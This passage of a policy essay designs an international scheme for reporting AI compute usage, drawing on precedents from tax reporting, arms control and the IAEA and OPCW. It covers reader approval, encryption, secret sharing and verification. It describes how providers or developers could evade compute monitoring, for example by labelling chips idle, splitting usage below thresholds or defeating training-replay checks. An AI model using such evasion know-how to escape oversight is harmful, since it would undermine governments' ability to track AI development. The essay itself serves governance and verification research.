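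Under the main multilateral agreement, two countries exchange reports only if each has chosen the other as a partner, so passing the review doesn't automatically give a country access to everyone's reports. Either country can suspend the exchange if it finds serious non-compliance, after consulting the other. This lets a government cut off a careless partner without asking the other members to vote.

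Access is uneven as a result. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* reports that 101 countries and territories had exchange agreements. About twenty others had reporting rules at home but no agreement to receive reports from abroad. A compute scheme could easily leave poorer countries in the same position unless its members helped them meet the security requirements.

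The security requirements haven't prevented every breach either. In July 2019 a hacker stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including some bank account data that foreign tax authorities had sent under a separate exchange system. Later that year, Switzerland received bank data from 12 countries and territories but sent them none. Eight of them, including Bulgaria, did not meet the international standards for confidentiality and security, and the other four had chosen not to receive data. Bulgaria's partners could stop sending new data, but they couldn't recover what the hacker had taken.

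Research on the tax reports also suggests that restricted disclosure can change behaviour. In 2020, Preetika Joshi compared companies just above and just below the €750 million revenue threshold for filing, and found that confidential reporting raised effective tax rates by one to two percentage points among those above it. The companies apparently responded to tax officials seeing the figures, even though the public couldn't.

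The evidence on publication is mixed. The European Union has required banks to publish similar figures since the mid-2010s. Michael Overesch and Hubertus Wolff found in 2021 that multinational banks paid more tax afterwards relative to banks the rule didn't affect, especially if they had operations in tax havens. Joshi, Edmund Outslay and Anh Persson found in 2020 that banks moved less income to low-tax countries, but found little evidence that overall tax avoidance had fallen. These results suggest that publication can have some effect, but a report doesn't have to be public to be useful.

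Compute reports are more sensitive because of their timing. Tax authorities usually exchange a company's report more than a year after the end of the year it covers, when a leak can do less damage. To give early notice of the French company's project, a compute report would have to reach its readers while the project was under way.

### Arms exporters and disclosure in tiers

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can go wrong when a group has no good way to remove a reader. Its 42 member states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Every six months they tell one another which major weapons they have delivered to countries outside the group. They also share information about export licences they have refused. If one member approves a sale of certain sensitive goods that another refused in the previous three years, it must tell the others,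 normally within 60 days. Sharing this information is meant to stop a buyer from going from one exporter to the next.

Members decide everything by consensus, including whom to admit. Russia is a member and China is not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sending it sensitive information was an obvious risk, but the other members had no procedure for expelling it, and Russia could block any collective decision. A compute-reporting scheme should therefore agree on its suspension rules before anyone joins, and a reader facing suspension should have no vote on it.

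Two proposals from 2024 would let AI developers disclose more to some readers than to others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would have developers report risks, accidents and safety measures to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of training runs, including the compute used, the cloud providers and the locations of the data centers. Most of what a usage report contains would therefore go only to governments.

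Kolt and colleagues would require government readers to have good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. None of these requirements depends on whether officials profess concern about AI. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive information only if they also contributed it. Reports shared with other developers and experts could omit the company's name, though Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may guess it anyway, as they could with a customer identified only by a code in a usage report.

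*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who can respond. Its proposal follows a practice in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. A coordinator inside the US government would receive evidence that an AI model had a dangerous ability and pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. For example, if a developer found before release that a model could attack computer networks, the government and AI developers could use the same ability to find and repair weak points in critical infrastructure.

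O'Brien and colleagues include compute providers among those who could respond, by adding security, keeping records, checking compliance or helping enforce rules. A usage report alone would rarely trigger such a response, but a coordinator could combine it with other evidence. For example, if testers had found that a model could help make biological weapons, officials would want to know who was renting enough chips to train a similar one.

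A usage reporting scheme can combine the two proposals. The recipient would keep the full record and give each reader only the fields it needed for a specific task, much as the EU's documentation form gives the AI Office a more precise compute figure than it gives national authorities.

### A procedure for admitting readers

An applicant would start by naming a task and the fields it needed. Suppose the European Commission wants to check whether the French company gave notice on time when its training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It needs the company's name, the dates of the rental, the compute total and whether the chips were used mostly for training, but not the name of the data center. A regulator whose only task is to track the growth of AI computing could do so with totals alone.

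The applicant would then have to provide evidence of the qualities that the task requires:

- **Ability to act:** the law or contract that gives it the task, and the staff who understand the figures.
- **Secrecy:** the results of a recent outside security test, a list of everyone who would have access, and a history of past breaches. METR has a certificate known as SOC 2 Type I, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date. A Type II certificate would be better evidence because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months.
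- **Restraint:** a legal ban on other uses, with penalties, and a separation between the readers and anyone who builds AI, buys chips or negotiates trade. Individual readers would declare their shareholdings.

Documents can't prove that an organisation will follow its own rules, so the authority could also run a six-month trial with invented customer records. If an invented rental turned up in a newspaper or a trade ministry's briefing, the authority would learn of the leak before sharing any real records.

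A panel of technical and legal experts from several countries would judge the applicant's fitness and give written reasons. Panel members wouldn't judge applications from their own government or employer. Each country would then decide whether to share its own companies' reports with the approved reader, as tax authorities do, but it couldn't stop other countries from sharing theirs. Countries that supplied many reports, such as the United States, would keep a lot of power under this rule, but they would be unlikely to join without it.

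The permission would list what the reader could do with the report. The Commission could use the report to question the French company or start an investigation. It couldn't give the report to a European competitor, use it in a trade dispute or pass it to officials deciding which AI companies to subsidise. Any penalty on a company that was based on a forbidden use would be void, as in the tax system. Officials also couldn't trade shares or bet in prediction markets where their knowledge might give them an advantage.

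The panel would check a sample of access records every year and require readers to reapply every three years. It would review a reader sooner after a change of government, a merger or the start of a new state AI project, because any of these could give a restrained reader a reason to misuse the reports.

If the recipient suspected a leak or misuse, it could immediately suspend access for 30 days. Only the panel could extend the suspension. Suspending access wouldn't erase what a reader had learned or recover hidden copies, which is another reason to have most readers consult records on the recipient's computers.

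A rejected or suspended reader, or a customer that objected to a particular reader, could appeal to people who had taken no part in the original decision. The record would stay closed to that reader during the appeal, because the authority can't undo a disclosure. An emergency might require an exception, but it should allow access only to the information needed to respond.

### Self-serving judgments

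A government might call its allies cautious and its rivals reckless regardless of the evidence. Companies have the same incentive, especially if being "cautious" gives them access to competitors' figures. The procedure reduces this problem by testing how applicants secure and use the reports rather than what their attitudes are. The panel could also publish how many applicants it accepted and rejected from each region, and why, so that outsiders could look for bias.

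These safeguards wouldn't remove politics from the decisions. Governments would still choose the panel, and a country that supplied most of the reports could threaten to stop supplying them. But a government that wanted to exclude a well-qualified rival would at least have to do so openly.

### Excluding the states whose cooperation matters most

Cautious actors might successfully share reports with each other while the projects that worry them most continue elsewhere. China has little reason to report its companies' compute use to a body that calls it incautious and shows it nothing in return. The same would be true of the United States if other countries judged that it was racing.

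The tax system lets governments send reports without receiving any, but those that do so have often chosen to. A rival power would want something in return, so every contributing state could receive basic information without passing the test for named records. It could see the reports on computing within its borders, under conditions suited to its security, and receive the same answers as every other member to a few fixed questions, such as whether any customer's total had passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the past six months.

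Even limited answers could encourage racing if they showed that two rivals were close, as the race models predict. But the answers wouldn't reveal who the customer was or when its next model might be ready. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would share detailed information with both the United States and China. That may be necessary for a ban on large training runs, but an early-notice scheme can start by sharing less.

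The basic level might not be enough to persuade China to join. In that case, the club could help allies share information, but it couldn't reassure either side that the other had no secret project.

### Competition law

Sharing usage reports among AI companies could also be illegal. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an arrangement that let tractor makers in Britain learn one another's sales from official vehicle registration data. The market had only a few large sellers, and the Commission thought such detailed information would weaken competition between them. The European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so giving each cloud provider the others' customer reports would raise a similar problem.

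The competition-law risk comes from passing the reports' information on to companies, since a government that reads the reports to enforce the law isn't exchanging information with competitors. In the tractor case, the Commission accepted totals for the whole industry and saw less harm in individual companies' figures once they were a year old. A compute scheme could likewise give companies only combined or old figures. Careful developers who wanted to use one another's current figures to agree on a slower pace would probably need explicit permission from competition authorities. Karnofsky also noted that developers would have to design such agreements carefully to avoid breaking competition law.

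### Leakage from one reader to the next

Every reader adds another place from which a report can leak. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With n readers:

probability of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

Suppose each reader of a report has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With ten readers, the probability of at least one leak is 18 percent. If each of the ten passes the report to three more, there are 40 readers and the probability rises to 55 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, and leaks aren't independent in practice, since one spy agency might attack several readers at once. But the calculation shows how quickly a small risk can grow when approved readers can share the report with others they choose.

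Readers should therefore have no right to pass a report on. If the European Commission thought the French authorities needed the report, it would ask the recipient, which would treat France as a new applicant. The same rule should apply within a government, so that approving one ministry doesn't give the others access. This would sometimes delay an investigation, but the recipient could keep an officer on duty to approve urgent requests the same day.

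The rule is harder to apply to conclusions. If METR read the French company's record and announced that "a European developer" had greatly expanded its training, some readers could guess which company it meant. An evaluator would have to check its public statements with the recipient before making them. The recipient could remove details that identified a customer but shouldn't be able to change the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator should be free to disclose that the recipient had removed something.

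## Protecting the reports and checking them

A regulator that combined usage reports from every provider would know more about the state of advanced AI than almost anyone else, so Sastry and colleagues worry about spies and about staff who leave for an AI company or another country. If that knowledge helped a careless developer catch up, the reporting scheme would worsen the problem it was meant to reduce.

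### Who might misuse the reports

Intruders can enter an organisation's systems through software it bought from someone else. In October 2026 researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems this way in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). A usage report contains similar information about customers, along with how much compute they use.

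An insider could steal the reports without breaking in. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room and pleaded not guilty. At an international body, an insider may be working for a member state's intelligence service.

Some people with permission to read a report could misuse it. A government might learn that a company critical of it had rented 5,000 chips, and press the provider to end the contract. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing can help those in power suppress dissent. Encryption does not protect against an official who holds the key, so this threat calls for legal limits.

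### The trade-off between transparency and security

A report reassures a rival only if the rival can check it, and checking may reveal things the reporting state has good reason to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive. It also mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first requirement is:

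(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that fails. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, since the model assumes that everyone can see a success.

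Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5. Monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts. If the inspected state can safely accept inspections that catch up to 60 percent, the two states can agree on any level from 44 to 60 percent. If it can safely accept only up to 30 percent, no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily notice a battleship under construction. They didn't limit military aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making them and inspections would have exposed too much. Britain, for example, feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had.

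In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. Iraq's fear of spying was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

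The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. States also refuse inspections because of domestic politics or because they are cheating. For compute, the theory suggests that some facts are much easier to check than others. Large data centers resemble battleships, since they take a long time to build and are hard to hide. The work inside them is more like aircraft production, because the same chips can run a chatbot or support a military project. A state could let others check the chip-hours in an ordinary commercial data center at modest risk, but it would hesitate if its army rented space in the same building.

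### Whether secrecy makes states share more

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could ease the trade-off by revealing only whether a state is complying. States would have to trust the monitor to keep everything else secret. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) analyzed new data on the intelligence that states gave the IAEA. They concluded that protecting this intelligence better led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

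This is good evidence that an agency's ability to keep secrets affects what it learns, but compute reporting would differ from this kind of sharing. The states were volunteering intelligence about other countries and mainly feared exposing how they had obtained it. A compute report would describe a state's own companies, and the law would require it. Other changes in the agency or in world politics might also explain part of the increase.

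*Secrets in Global Governance*, a draft book by Carnegie and Carson, extends the argument to company data such as customer lists. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its defence. Canada might have shared more if it had trusted the recipient with its companies' secrets.

Carnegie and Carson also warn that states gain quiet influence over an agency when they choose what to tell it. A duty to report every customer above a threshold allows less of this influence than voluntary tips do.

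### How the chemical and nuclear agencies keep secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has detailed published rules for handling confidential information. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets it demand only the minimum information it needs. Staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it, and as far as possible the OPCW stores that information in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility. Inspectors can leave the most sensitive plans and photographs locked up at the site.

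A member state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose secrets even after their job ends. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly and, in serious cases, can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution. A separate commission handles disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation.

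A compute scheme could copy most of this, with two exceptions. The OPCW routinely gives its members one another's yearly declarations, and doing the same with usage reports would give the French company's record to every competitor's government. The OPCW also accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, but a company that lost a year's lead because of a leak should be able to claim compensation from someone.

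The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) grades information by the damage its release could do and the advantage it could give particular people or states. The second test is useful for compute reports because it would strongly protect a rental's end date until the customer released its next model, and protect it less afterwards.

The IAEA's agreement with Iran contains similar rules. The agency may require only the minimum information and may share it only with its board and with staff who need it. If Iran considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be ready to examine the design documents in Iran without taking them away. The agency may not publish even a summary of Iran's nuclear material unless its board decides to and Iran agrees.

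The agency has been less open about its rules for releasing documents. Its board adopted a more liberal policy in 1996 but had not published it 19 years later, according to the National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. A compute agency should publish its secrecy rules, because otherwise customers can't tell whether it follows them.

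### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has complained about leaks from the IAEA since at least 2005. The agency's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces Iran's fullest complaint. Iran alleged that journalists obtained confidential reports before the agency's board had discussed them, that more than 1,000 people could read the reports on a website for member states, and that former officials had broken their duty of secrecy. It also objected to the amount of detail in the reports, such as quantities of nuclear material in grams.

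Journalists regularly quote the agency's restricted reports on the day member states receive them. But that doesn't show who leaked them, since many governments have copies. The letter names one former official but doesn't describe any particular secret that the official revealed. The complaint about detail is a dispute over what the board needs to know, not over a leak.

The agency circulated the letter at Iran's request without answering the letter's claims in the same document. In May 2025 the agency accused Iran of having collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents.

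The leaks' effect on Iran's cooperation is hard to isolate, because they gave Iran an argument for steps it had other reasons to take. Less than three weeks after the 2021 letter, Iran stopped applying the agreement that gave inspectors their widest access. It acted under a law its parliament had passed the previous December, mainly to put pressure on other countries over sanctions. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials said the agency had paved the way for the attacks.

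Other members have also distrusted the agency's dealings with intelligence services. In 2011, the agency suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, partly on the basis of intelligence from member states. Russia protested, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2012). Protecting intelligence may persuade some states to share more while making others suspect that the agency is working against them. A compute body could reduce this suspicion by keeping tips from intelligence services apart from ordinary reports and checking each tip independently before acting on it.

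### Protecting the record of one rental

The recipient can best protect the French company by collecting only the data it needs. It can also separate the company's name from the usage data it does collect.

A customer code protects the company only if a thief can't work out whose it is. If every provider made the code by applying the same public formula to the company's name, a thief could apply it to the names of a few dozen AI developers and look for a match. A separate office should instead give each ultimate owner a random code and keep the only list matching codes to names, but no usage figures. The recipient would store the usage figures under these codes, so a thief would usually have to break into both organizations to learn how much compute a particular company used.

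The same principle can protect a complete file. The recipient can encrypt it so that any two of three custodians, such as officials in three countries, can open it by combining their keys. A thief with one key cannot read the file, and it stays readable if one custodian loses a key or refuses to cooperate. With a sole custodian, a refusal could block all access. In 2021 Iran and the IAEA agreed that some cameras at nuclear sites would keep running while Iran held the recordings, and the agency then had no access to them for years.

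An access log should record who opened a file, when and for what task. A different organisation should hold the log, so that a dishonest employee can't erase an entry. The recipient could also keep putting invented customers in the files after a reader's trial period. Each reader's files would contain a different one, so if its record leaked, the recipient would know which reader to investigate.

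Each record should have a deletion date that also covers backups. Two years might be enough for contract details, unless an investigation is under way. Investigators would lose some evidence, but they could still use totals recorded as ranges to study long-term growth.

Technical measures do little to stop an authorised official from using a report against a customer. Sastry and colleagues suggest procedural safeguards such as internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. The law could also require a court order for any use outside the reader's approved task. The recipient could tell customers afterwards who had read their records, unless that would damage an investigation.

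### Adding three figures without revealing them

A recipient can calculate a customer's total without seeing what each provider reported. Suppose the French company rents from an American, a Japanese and a Saudi provider, and its ceilings with them are 7, 5 and 4, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each provider splits its figure into three numbers and sends one to each of three custodians. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its real figure. Sums start again from 0 at 100, so 107 counts as 7.

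| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American provider | 31 | 58 | 18 | 7 |
| Japanese provider | 64 | 12 | 29 | 5 |
| Saudi provider | 90 | 45 | 69 | 4 |
| Total on the 100-hour clock | 85 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Each custodian adds up its own column and sends only the result to the recipient. The three results add up to 116, which counts as 16, so the customer's total is 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Custodian 1 has seen 31, 64 and 90, and can learn nothing about the real figures from them. Even two custodians working together couldn't recover those figures, but all three could.

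In 2008 Danish farmers used a more elaborate version of this method to trade sugar beet contracts without revealing their bids. With such a version, the recipient could learn only whether the total had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

The method cannot detect a false figure. If the Japanese provider enters 1 instead of 5, the total falls to 12 and nobody notices. Each provider should therefore sign and keep the record behind its figure, so that an auditor can check it later. Also, if the total is published, two providers can share their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's.

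### How long encryption will keep the secret

The three numbers in each row still have to travel over the internet. A spy who recorded all of them could read the real figure after breaking the encryption, even if the recipient had deleted its copy.

This risk grew in late 2026. In November, according to a report on Digg, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) didn't name the algorithms, but said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the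 first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has proposed testing whether the current encryption will last at least x + y years, where x is how long the information must stay secret and y is how long switching to stronger encryption will take. If the switch takes a year, the current encryption would have to last two years to protect a rental's end date, which may be sensitive for one year, and six years to protect a laboratory's growth, which may be sensitive for five. Relying on it for two years may be a reasonable bet if the weaknesses prove hard to exploit, but relying on it for six looks reckless now that AI models are finding new attacks.

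A reporting scheme should therefore adopt the newer standards before it receives its first report. These standards may also have weaknesses. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a future standard. No encryption can safely protect a full named record for decades, which is another reason to collect less data.

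### Checking declared and undeclared use

Protecting a report does not ensure that it is true. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute are as stated and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for all the chips in known data centers and looking for hidden data centers.

A usage report makes the first task fairly easy. Auditors can compare the French company's chip-hours with its contract, its payments and the provider's machine records. The company can also file its own report of the rental, so a false report would require both companies to give the same false account. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement in which developers announce large training runs in advance and providers check for the announcement before granting access.

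Auditors can look for undeclared use by comparing a data center's total capacity with the use its provider reports. Suppose the building in Malaysia has 30,000 chips, which makes 64.8 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The provider reports 43.2 million for the French company, 13 million for other customers, and 4.3 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves another 4.3 million unexplained, equal to about 2,000 chips running for the full 90 days. Those chips could have done up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to require a separate report under the thresholds suggested earlier.

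The provider could hide the gap by calling those chips idle. A power meter might not expose this, because 2,000 chips draw only about 2.8 of the building's 42 megawatts, and changes in cooling could mask the difference. Testing randomly chosen chips with Belfield's puzzles would work better, because an inspector who tested 45 chips would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 2,000.

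None of this would reveal an undeclared data center. To find one, governments can compare chip sales with declared chips, use satellite images and other intelligence, and encourage employees to report it.

Checking the label "mostly training" is harder, because it involves the customer's work. Baker and colleagues discuss repeating small parts of a job. The developer saves copies of its model as training proceeds, and inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random. A small computer that both sides trust repeats the training from the first copy to the second and reports only whether the result matches the second copy. Researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to defeat this test.

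The same computer could use confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this can already support some checks but probably can't keep the data safe from every state.

### What is ready in 2026

The table applies the methods that Baker and colleagues assessed in 2025, together with an ordinary audit, to the French company's rental.

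| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of contracts, payments and chip-hours | The reported amount and dates | Usable now |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips are as busy as the provider says | Basic meters exist; versions that resist tampering by a state need work |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared job | Needs research and trials |
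| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of the chips' activity | Some features are common, but rivals couldn't yet rely on them |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | False records and hidden data centers | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centers and secret customers | In use, but hard to show to other states |

Baker and colleagues concluded that states could probably get around the methods that rely on chips or attached devices until researchers made substantial progress. No government appears to have used those methods to check a rival's compute since then. In the expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic is that developing the methods will take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

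A national authority can start checking its own providers now, since it can inspect their books and penalize false reports. Two rival states could compare records and make limited visits to commercial data centers, but they couldn't yet prove to each other what the chips were doing.

### When a state refuses a check

Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a serious violation, as they do with nuclear treaties. That inference can be wrong, as it was in Iraq. A safer rule would treat refusal as a breach of the duty to report, with its own penalty, and leave open whether the state is hiding a training run. The inspectors could also offer a less revealing check, as the missile negotiators did with their sensor.

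The recipient should usually raise an unexplained gap in private first. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken international rules, because other states see that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it. If the gap remains after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, the recipient should tell the other members, because otherwise a powerful state could keep a violation private indefinitely.

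### Signs that the scheme is failing

The easiest warning sign to spot would be a fall in the number of reports while chip sales were rising. Customers might be moving to providers in countries outside the scheme, or providers might have found that nobody penalises them for not filing. The fall could also have an innocent cause, such as several customers merging.

Too many customers just below a threshold would be suspicious as well. If an audit found 30 customers with between 0.9 and 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and only five with between 1 and 1.1 × 10²⁵, some of the 30 would probably be splitting or mislabelling their usage. It would also be a bad sign if auditors never found mistakes, because even honest companies make some.

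The recipient should worry about security if an invented customer from its files appeared elsewhere, or if readers opened records unrelated to their tasks. Slower changes are easier to miss. Officials might keep postponing deletion dates, put one manager in charge of both the usage figures and the office that holds the keys, or let emergency access become routine. Each step might seem sensible at the time, but together they would undo most of the protection.

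Governments losing trust in the scheme might send their reports later, leave more fields blank, or exempt more data centers as military sites. Even punctual, accurate and secret reports could be useless if the recipient kept learning about large training runs after they had finished, or if nobody with the power to act ever questioned a customer. Companies would then be risking a leak for almost no benefit.
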